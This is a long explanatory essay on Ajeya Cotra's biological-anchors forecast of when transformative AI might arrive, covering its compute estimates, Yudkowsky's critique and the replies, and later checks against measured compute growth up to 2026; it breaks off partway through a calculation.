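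Cotra considered much longer horizons because the standard training method uses data very inefficiently. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job involving language. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model to become a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar to animals, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to see which of two slightly different learners is better, each training example has to be that long too.

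By 2020 meta-learning had produced little, and Cotra used her formula to check whether the model could explain this. She considered a network that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, with a horizon of one hour. If it needs 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, more than a bee's brain but less than a mouse's, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At her 2020 price for compute, that would have cost $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. But the result fits equally well with meta-learning being hard for some reason other than cost.

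She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward actions they expect to help later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, whose matches last about 20 minutes, played well with a horizon of two minutes because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

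The average horizon depends heavily on how far such methods go. In one version, Cotra supposed that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody had measured the share for a transformative task, and Cotra did not claim to know it.

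### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra sets this period at 32 years, or about a billion seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raises the median a thousandfold, because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, for example, had about 10,000 human lifetimes of practice.

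That gives 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still low enough to conflict with the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, and large companies could have spent hundreds of times as much. Cotra reasoned that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it, or at least have earned a great deal from something close to it. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and had little effect on the other distributions.

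For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the model at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but gave it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. She assumed a horizon of one to 32 years, and her median estimate was 3 × 10³³ FLOP. She was skeptical of this anchor because the network would have to work with over a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary one of the same power. Also, if the genome set the number of parameters, training the video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, yet nobody had managed to train one despite various attempts.

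The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by the brains of all the animals that lived between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. Cotra thought engineers could improve on natural selection, but she did not lower the median, partly because she might have undercounted, for example by ignoring what came before true neurons.

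### How Cotra weighted the anchors

A weight is the probability that the true requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor implies. Cotra assigned them by judgment.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
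| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary of the model gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, while the report's text gives them 20% and 15%, respectively.

The medium horizon gets the most weight because Cotra thought it likely that researchers could shorten a natural horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, but less likely that they could do so by five or six. She regarded the long-horizon network as the default if no such shortcut works. She put the chance that it or something needing less compute would be enough at 80%, though she could see how someone might defend about one-third. These weights are opinions, and the report has no procedure for settling disagreements about them.

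Cotra gave the last 10% of the probability to the possibility that training would take more computation than evolution did. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would justify 50%. AlphaStar's training used less computation than all the world's early animals performed in a second, yet it produced a strong StarCraft player. Natural selection was also inefficient, because populations were much larger than the search required and an animal's survival depended only loosely on its abilities. The AlphaStar comparison is good evidence that engineers can beat evolution at particular skills, but weaker evidence about efficient learning, the ability Cotra thought most likely to require a lot of computation. When calculating dates, she assumed that transformative AI will not arrive this century if training does take more computation than evolution.

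### What developers can afford

The forecast of supply starts from about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, which Cotra called optimistic even for a well-optimized training run. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP, a ceiling she based on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

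To estimate how fast algorithms would improve, Cotra started from a study of image recognition that had found a 44-fold gain in efficiency from 2012, or a halving of the computation needed about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years for a transformative model, because image recognition researchers could try to reach the same score on a fixed test with less computation, and nobody could yet do that for a transformative model. She also capped the total gain at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

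*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's later review of the forecast, quotes Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The date is sensitive to this input because, over 30 years, the compute requirement falls about 1,000-fold if it halves every three years and about 33,000-fold if it halves every two.

### One anchor worked through to a year

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the supply of computation meets the requirement. In this simplified version, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and US GDP grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. Every five years, a dollar buys four times as much computation, the requirement falls to a quarter of its previous level, and the budget for that run grows 5.7-fold until it reaches its ceiling.

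| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Largest run (FLOP) | Required (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion (ceiling) | 4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

In the model, the training run becomes affordable in 2044. In 2025 it was too expensive by a factor of about 20 million. Larger budgets close more of that gap than either cheaper computation or better algorithms, but they reach the model's spending ceiling around 2042. After that, the gap closes at about two-thirds of its earlier rate.

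With the same supply forecast, the short-horizon median becomes affordable around 2035 and the long-horizon median around 2058, if neither prices nor algorithms have hit their limits by then. Assuming a horizon of a year instead of half a minute therefore delays the date by more than two decades.

### From seven weights to one curve

Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median, so in any given year there is some chance that its requirement is already affordable. The model multiplies that chance by the anchor's weight and adds up the results:

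P(affordable by year Y) = Σ weight × P(affordable by year Y, if that anchor is right).

The table below applies this to 2052. The weights are Cotra's, but the chances in the third column are invented to show how the sum works.

| Anchor | Weight | Chance of being affordable by 2052 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Genome | 10% | 65% | 6.5% |
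| Medium horizon | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Evolution | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| More than any anchor | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gives a 10% probability by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

The early part of the curve depends on the anchors that require the least compute. In the simplified forecast, the largest run of 2031 is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime anchor's median but below the medians of all the other anchors. Most of the 10% probability must therefore come from the lifetime anchor and the lower end of the short-horizon one. Anyone who rejects both anchors will see almost no chance of AGI before the mid-2030s.

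The curve flattens in later years because the supply of computation is limited. If by 2100 computation is a million times cheaper than in 2020, the largest budget is $2.2 trillion (1% of GDP after 80 years of 3% growth), and algorithms have improved by five orders of magnitude, the largest run would equal about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, still short of the evolution anchor's median. The curve therefore excludes most of that anchor's weight and the 10% that Cotra set aside, so it ends near the 80% she gave to the long-horizon network and anchors that need less computation.

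### What Cotra thought the curve got wrong

Cotra expected the curve to be too high in the near term and too low in the long term. According to Epoch AI, she thought unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that was already affordable. But she thought that, given several decades, researchers would probably find ways to build transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

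All six anchors also rest on the assumption, quoted from the report in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, that running the model accounts for nearly all the computation used in training. This assumption is safe for a model that learns from text or video, because feeding it data takes little computation. For a model that has to learn in a detailed simulated world, the simulation might take more computation than the model, and training would then require more than the anchors estimate.

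Cotra told Filan that the model's estimate of the computation needed for training spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and that she thought this uncertainty was larger than that from everything the model leaves out. She thought people should have been very uncertain about the date before the report and should remain so after it. She was mainly arguing against people who expected AGI any day because brain-sized computers were already cheap, and people who put it some 70 years away. The report gave reasons to think that training could cost far more than running one brain-sized computer without being out of reach for many decades.

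Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, likewise treats the model as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Open Philanthropy's main practical question was whether transformative AI had a substantial chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, because that would justify spending more on AI risk and directing the money at existing companies and methods. For that decision, the model's 10% probability by 2031 mattered more than its median date.

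## Arguments that biology cannot supply a date, and the replies

Cotra's report soon became one of the main sources for people forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a 2023 survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common basis for such views, after people's own reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had attacked the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, calling it "the trick that never works". Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote a long reply, and several researchers argued with Yudkowsky and each other in the comments.

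Most of Yudkowsky's essay concerns the method, but he also disliked the date. He expected AGI well before 2050, and *Biological Anchors*, an early review of the dispute, mentions that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He also teased Open Philanthropy for predicting AGI in thirty years, the interval AI forecasters supposedly always choose.

### One known quantity out of three

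Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on three quantities: the available computing power, the state of knowledge, and the computation AGI would require given that knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend. He argues that ignorance of either of the other two is enough to make a predicted date unreliable, so extra care in estimating computing power is wasted.

He illustrates this with a joke. Suppose the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If it is 200 today and the smartest people have an IQ of 190, then in 15 years somebody will be able to destroy the world. Even if the rate of decline were exactly right, the date would be worthless, because nobody has any idea whether today's minimum is 200. Combining estimates from five different methods would not help.

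Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replies that an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by only ten years under Moore's Law. This works as a defense against measurement errors, but not if the forecaster has measured the wrong thing, because then the error could be any size. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain. Cotra's estimate for training is, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, 13 orders of magnitude larger, an error Moravec would not have allowed for.

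Cotra allowed for errors that large, because the medians of her anchors are just as far apart. Yudkowsky's argument therefore weakens her median more than her range. He would answer that even a wide range is irrelevant if it is built from irrelevant numbers. Whether the numbers are irrelevant is a separate question.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the attention to computing power. He agreed that progress in AI depends on computation, human effort and time, but computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and human effort by only a few. He thought that most plausible ways of dividing the credit gave more of it to hardware, so forecasters should use all three inputs but put the most work into the one that changes most. He cited experiments that run old and new programs on old and new machines, and natural experiments such as the end of Dennard scaling.

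Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thought this compared the wrong things. In her view, the number of researchers determines how fast knowledge of algorithms grows, so a workforce of constant size would still add to that knowledge every year. She also doubted that old methods could match new ones with any realistic amount of extra computation. As an example, she asked whether a chatbot in the style of Eliza, a 1960s program that turned the user's statements into questions, could compete with GPT-3 if it ran on a big enough computer.

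### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If AGI should arrive when computers can match the brain's use of a resource, it should have arrived when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they would find the same argument about computation just as absurd if they knew how brains and future AI systems use computation.

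Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect a large difference between the number of operations the brain uses and the number a human-level mind on a chip would need. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a fraction of a second takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is not generally possible. Some tasks that take the brain an enormous number of operations may therefore take a chip far fewer. Yudkowsky was confident that a human-level mind could run on fewer operations than the brain uses, but he did not claim to know how many fewer, or when anyone would learn to build one.

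Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, not counting wasted power. It would have to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. He also thought scientists were more likely to match the brain's computational efficiency, which depends on software, than its energy efficiency, which depends on hardware.

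This is a fair answer to the charge that the two comparisons are equally empty. More training compute does make AI systems better, while more electricity helps only by powering more compute. But a forecaster cannot work out how much compute AGI requires from a steady relation between compute and performance alone, and still needs the biological comparison to estimate that amount. The evidence for that comparison is the rough match Moravec described between machines and animals, which Yudkowsky thought was poor even in Moravec's time. He argued that if engineers could use computation as well as evolution did, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to a spider's agility and vision.

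### New methods and faster old ones

Cotra's model accounts for better methods by assuming that the computation required halves over a fixed period. Yudkowsky objects that this treats a new method as a faster version of the old one. Because developers want the cheapest route to AGI they can find, he expected them to choose a method that uses computation differently, rather than train a network of 300 trillion parameters with improved versions of 2020 techniques.

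His example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the results of 107 models of about half a dozen types. Using the same computation for one large neural network, as a researcher might today, would have gained the winners little, because nobody then knew how to train deep networks well. A forecaster at the time could not have estimated how much computation a large deep network would need, since the method hardly existed.

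Yudkowsky then ran Cotra's assumption backward. If the requirement halves every two to three years, two things should have been possible:

- researchers with no technique invented after 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with about twice its computation;
- researchers with the techniques of 2006 could have built a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016.

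He thought both were plainly false. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, dates from 2017, and in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks more than a few layers deep.

Cotra replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that her requirement for a given year is the computation a large team of good researchers would buy if they started work that year. The team would have two to five years, could spend as much as it liked, even ten quadrillion dollars, and would follow the best plan it could devise. She did not mean the computation needed with that year's published techniques. On her definition, she thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was not sure of the ratios. Daniel Kokotajlo added that the halving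 time is an average, so progress on some tasks would be much faster.

Under Cotra's definition, the back-tests do not refute the model, but the requirement is very hard to observe. Nobody gave the researchers of 2006 unlimited computation and five years, so nobody knows what they would have invented. The history of AI therefore cannot support the model either, except on tasks where someone has measured how the computation needed fell over time. For language models, such measurements mostly point to faster progress than Cotra assumed.

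Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky was too sure that the method of building AI would change. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data had been behind most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Researchers had changed approach more often before 2012, but perhaps only because they were making less progress. He thought a new paradigm by 2040 was quite possible, but he was not confident that one would arrive.

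Later developments partly support both Yudkowsky and Cotra. Yudkowsky's example of a method that might need less computation was the "mixture of experts", in which only part of a network works on each piece of text. He did not expect it to go far, but it has become common. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Developers did find a more efficient way to use computation, as he said they would, but they did it by modifying the kind of network Cotra had in mind.

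### What the chess programs showed

Shulman and Kosoy disagreed about how much credit hardware and software each deserve, and chess offers a way to measure this. Paul Christiano had commissioned experiments in which old and modern chess programs played with varying amounts of computation. He compared Fritz, the 1995 World Computer Chess Champion, with Stockfish 8, released in 2016. He avoided later versions of Stockfish that contain a neural network because he wanted to exclude the computation used in training and count only what the program uses during a game.

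A team could have won the 1995 championship on about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computation if it had modern software, and on less than a thousandth if it had modern hardware and the old software. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as many orders of magnitude as software, even though investment in software had grown faster.

Christiano then pointed out that the answer reverses if the target is the 2015 standard of play, and software seems far more important. Fritz gains less and less from extra computation as it gets stronger, so no practical amount would bring it up to the level of Stockfish 8.

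Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, sketched a formula that behaves this way. He ignored all the constants and took a program's rating to be

rating = log(log C) + t,

where C is computation, t is time, and the second term stands for steady improvement in software. If computation grows exponentially, so that C = eᵗ, the rating is log t + t, and it rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and the 1 from software. When t is 0.5, hardware contributes twice as much as software. When t is 5, it contributes a fifth as much. Steiner fitted this by eye and warned against reading much into it, but it shows how hardware can dominate early and software later while both improve at a constant pace.

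Chess therefore gives no fixed rate at which better software substitutes for computation, because the rate depends on the standard of performance. This is awkward for any model that expresses algorithmic progress as a single halving time. For AGI, the relevant standard is one that no program had reached in 2020. If 2020 methods could reach it with enough computation, a halving time makes sense. If they would level off first, as Fritz does, the computation required with 2020 methods is either enormous or undefined.

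Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, suggested how the trend could stay smooth. Each algorithm improves with more computation over some range, and researchers usually find a successor with a longer range by the time the old one stops improving. Growth in computation would then predict progress fairly well, even though no single algorithm accounts for all of it. Kosoy found it suspicious that such different algorithms should all fall on one curve. She also noted that Xu's explanation gives little support to Cotra's neural-network anchors, which estimate the computation needed to scale current algorithms to the size of a brain. If current algorithms stop improving before they reach that size, their successors may need a very different amount.

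### Bounding the date

Karnofsky accepted much of this. On Cold Takes he conceded that Cotra's model treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run, an assumption he thought was almost certainly wrong. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first and attract money and attention. They would then take over broader tasks as companies gathered data on how people used them, until some combination of systems could automate enough of science to be transformative. He contrasted Cotra's model with a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature. Her model leaves out influences that are certain to matter, so it cannot be used to identify the most likely year.

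He used the model to set limits on which probabilities are reasonable. According to Cotra's figures, by 2060 developers could afford nearly any training run that anyone has reason to think necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be "mildly surprised" if that were not enough. He usually translates mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof.

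| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The ranges come from Karnofsky's judgment as much as from the model. They are wide enough to include very different views, but they still exclude some. Someone who gives transformative AI a 5% chance by 2060, for example, has to explain why the large amount of computation expected by then would be of little use.

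Cotra had likewise expected that routes cheaper than the one her report highlighted would make the model's dates too late, and that missing data or other obstacles would make them too early. She assumed these errors would roughly cancel and treated the result as a central estimate. Karnofsky was right to object that much of Yudkowsky's essay reads as though the model assumed AGI would come from the methods of 2020.

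A limit of this kind still requires the highlighted route to work. Yudkowsky's imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky has called the estimate almost uninformative about the date, but also predictably too late because researchers will find methods that need less compute. An estimate that is predictably too late gives an upper limit, which is information. The spokesman asks him to choose, and Yudkowsky's own character admits "there's some justice to that". He then separates the two opinions. He thinks the biological estimate, on its own terms, gives very little information about when AGI will arrive, and his own view of AI leads him to think Open Philanthropy's dates are too late.

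The revised position is consistent, since a person can think a thermometer is broken and also think that the room is warmer than it reads. But with this revision, Yudkowsky's point about ever-improving knowledge no longer counts against the model by itself. It shows that the estimate is too high only if training a brain-sized network would have produced AGI, and in that case the estimate is a useful upper limit. He can call the estimate useless only if he doubts that the training would work, which he does.

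Christiano argued that anyone who says a forecasting method does not work should compare it with an alternative. He thought forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well next to others, including Yudkowsky's own from the 1990s. Yudkowsky declined to name a median year. He advised people to adopt plans that would work with two years' warning or less, and he denied that doubt about his own views should move him toward Open Philanthropy's date. Planning for short notice is sensible if dates are unpredictable, but an organization deciding how to spend money over 20 years still has to assume some probability distribution over dates, even if only implicitly.

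Karnofsky considered another objection stronger than any that Yudkowsky had emphasized. Training needs suitable data or practice environments as well as computation, and a reader of his reply pointed out that nobody knew what data would teach a machine to do science, or how to test whether it had learned. Karnofsky agreed that this might be a major obstacle. He answered that once computation was plentiful, money and talent would move to whatever was holding AI back, and that several decades is a long time. This answer is plausible for 2060 or 2100, but it gives little support to a date in the 2030s.

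### Whether a scaled-up GPT would stall

Yudkowsky thought the route might fail because he suspected that the exact design of GPT, enlarged to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained with the techniques of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would perform about as well as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". GPT-4 did not appear until 15 months later, so he meant roughly one more step of progress.

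Nobody has tested this guess directly, which would mean training a network of 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. By Cotra's formula, even with a horizon of one second, training it would take more than 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any training run to date has used.

The nearest evidence comes from smaller increases in scale. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, which it had improved mainly by scaling up training on text prediction. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 9% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 87%. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

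Scaling therefore still produced a real improvement beyond GPT-4, which is evidence against an early stall. The change of method produced a larger one, at least in mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also changed the data and the later stages of training between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The best systems since then, including GPT-5, combine larger scale with the new training, so their successes cannot show how far the 2021 method alone would have gone.

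The guess was wrong if it meant that this line of research was nearly exhausted, but it looks better if it meant that developers would need more than a bigger GPT. Even so, the addition was another way of training the same kind of network. According to Astral Codex Ten, the assumptions in Cotra's report that other people challenged have mostly held up, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky's separate opinion that the dates were too late has so far held up better than his doubts about scaling.

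### Evolution as an upper limit

Anyone who doubts that current methods can reach AGI may still accept an upper limit on the computation needed, based on evolution, which produced human intelligence. With enough computation, researchers could in principle repeat the process. Karnofsky relied on this argument for his probability for 2100. On his reading of the model, developers could by then afford as many computations as all the animals in history performed. The simplified forecast given earlier reaches only about a fifth of that number.

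Around 2006, Yudkowsky had dismissed a similar figure, about 10⁴³ operations, as ridiculously high because he thought the approach appealed only to people with no idea how to design a mind. That is a good reason to reject the figure as a median, but little reason to reject it as a maximum. Elsewhere in the essay, he allows that in 1960, with a large enough computer, a vast evolutionary contest between programs might have been the easiest way to get AGI.

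Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into an amount of computation, rather than by counting animals. An earlier version of this calculation had used the physical minimum of energy per operation, which gives a very high total. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and then that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They regard both figures as upper limits because most organisms turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do.

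Both are close to Cotra's estimate, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If a 20-watt brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that sunlight could power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution in Cotra's calculation. A total near 10⁴¹ therefore depends on further assumptions, such as how little of the energy reached a nervous system.

Even a perfect count of the computation animals' brains performed would leave out the computation needed to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt first set out to estimate that too, but gave up because they made little progress. Karnofsky suspected that the environment could be fairly simple, because much of what made human life demanding was competition with other people, and AI systems could compete with each other. If he is right, the simulation might add little to the total, but if intelligence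 depends on the detailed physics of bodies, plants and weather, the simulation might take far more computation than the brains.

Observer selection is a subtler problem. If evolution on a planet like Earth produces intelligent life with probability p, researchers who repeat the process should expect to need about 1/p attempts, or about 10⁴¹/p FLOP in total. If p is one in a thousand, that is 10⁴⁴ FLOP. People cannot estimate p from the fact that evolution succeeded here, because on the planets where it failed there is nobody to make the estimate. Philosophers disagree about how much this limits the inference, and some hold that a person's own existence is evidence that observers are common. Better evidence comes from octopuses and crows, which became clever separately from apes. This suggests that evolution can reach at least that level without extraordinary luck. The last step to human intelligence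 happened only once, so there is no similar evidence about how likely it was.

Researchers would also have to choose what to search through. Natural selection worked on genomes that build brains out of living cells. A search over computer programs needs a space of designs that contains a general intelligence and is small enough for the search to find it. Nobody knows how to specify such a space. If the space is badly chosen, 10⁴¹ FLOP might produce nothing, and the 10% probability that Cotra reserved for compute requirements above evolution's has to cover this case along with the others.

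Some of Karnofsky's readers doubted that such a distant limit matters, since AGI would presumably arrive long before anyone could afford 10⁴¹ FLOP. One reply was a thought experiment in which every government bans training runs more than ten times larger than today's, and then somebody proves that a run a hundred times larger than today's would produce AGI. Nobody could legally carry out that run, but AGI should seem much closer than before the proof, because if a hundred times is enough today, ten times may be enough after a few more years of research.

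For example, if the compute required for AGI is equally likely to fall in any of the next 20 orders of magnitude, each has a 5% chance. If the upper limit is 40 orders of magnitude away, each has a 2.5% chance, so the position of the limit changes the odds for the next few years. A critic replied that brute-force evolution and neural networks are different methods, and that the compute one needs is no guide to the compute the other needs. If neural networks level off below human intelligence, they will do so regardless of how much compute evolution took. Spreading the probability evenly is a reasonable way to express ignorance about a single number, but it assumes that researchers will keep finding methods between their current ones and evolution.

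## Checking the model's inputs against 2020 to 2026

It is too early to tell whether Cotra's median date for transformative AI, in the 2050s, was wrong. But her model also forecast spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress for the years since 2020, and researchers have measured all three. In a February 2026 review, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded that these inputs had grown much faster than Cotra expected, mainly because she had misjudged one of them. He drew on a check of a later model that Tom Davidson built on hers.

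### Davidson's successor model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), compares the computation available with the computation AGI would require, as Cotra's does. It measures both in effective compute. Davidson assumed that developers would reach AGI by improving and enlarging current systems rather than by inventing a new kind.

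In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up research until transformative AI arrives. Davidson added the contribution of less capable systems before then. He estimated how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and guessed that AGI would take 10,000 times as much. Between those two levels, AI automates a growing share of the research on chips and software, so effective compute grows faster and the next systems can automate more. Spending also jumps once investors realize how much money AI could make. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the result as about three years to go from automating 20% of jobs to automating all of them.

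This feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Oddly, if a forecaster keeps the requirement for AGI fixed but shrinks the 10,000-fold gap, the forecast date moves later, because the first useful systems appear later and have less time to help.

Epoch AI programmed the model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs. Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and gave five arguments for later dates, though other critics thought the dates were already too late.

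### What developers spent and what it bought

In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. The table compares both sets of rates with the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, when she expected spending to grow more slowly.

| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.5× |
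| Computation per dollar | 1.3× | Barely grows | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Training compute | 1.9× | 1.9× | 4× to 5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× to 1.4× | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | About 2.5× | About 2.5× | About 12× |

Davidson's spending figure combines annual growth of 19% in the share of the world economy that goes to computing, 55% in the share of computing that goes to training, and 3% in the world economy.

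Astral Codex Ten gives slightly lower measurements of 3.6-fold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, which multiply to about 10.7-fold a year for effective compute. The review also gives 3.6-fold as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected, which may be a slip or an average that includes the rapid rise in spending Cotra assumed before 2025. Crox puts Davidson's figure at about 2.5-fold, and Cotra's assumptions for later years multiply to the same number, so 2.5-fold is the better figure for comparison.

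Cotra's forecast of spending has been more accurate so far than the growth rates suggest. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released that February. The run used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁶ for 2025 in the simplified version of her forecast given earlier. Alexander is therefore right that she came close on spending and prices. Her forecast of training compute will be far off only if spending keeps growing at the measured rate through the late 2020s, when she expected it to double every two years.

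So far, spending shows no sign of slowing to that rate. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include experiments and serving customers as well as training. GPT-4.5's training run cost about 6% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, so a company's total can grow quickly even if its largest run does not. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

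The best model does not necessarily come from the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly twice as much as GPT-4 but less than GPT-4.5.

Cotra and Davidson left out the length of training runs. A developer who uses the same chips for six months instead of three gets twice the computation. But runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a rival who starts later will have better chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve by a factor of eᵍᵗ in t years, and each run uses the ones available at its start. To get the most effective compute by a fixed deadline, a developer should start 1/g years before the deadline. If chips and methods improve fourfold a year, g is about 1.4 and the best length is about nine months. Longer runs can raise the growth rate of training compute for a few years, but a forecaster should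 not extend that part of the trend to 2040.

### Thirty years or twelve

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. It is an illustration, not the output of either model, because it leaves out spending limits, feedback and the spread of each estimate. If effective compute grows by a factor of G every year, closing a gap of D orders of magnitude takes

D ÷ log₁₀ G years.

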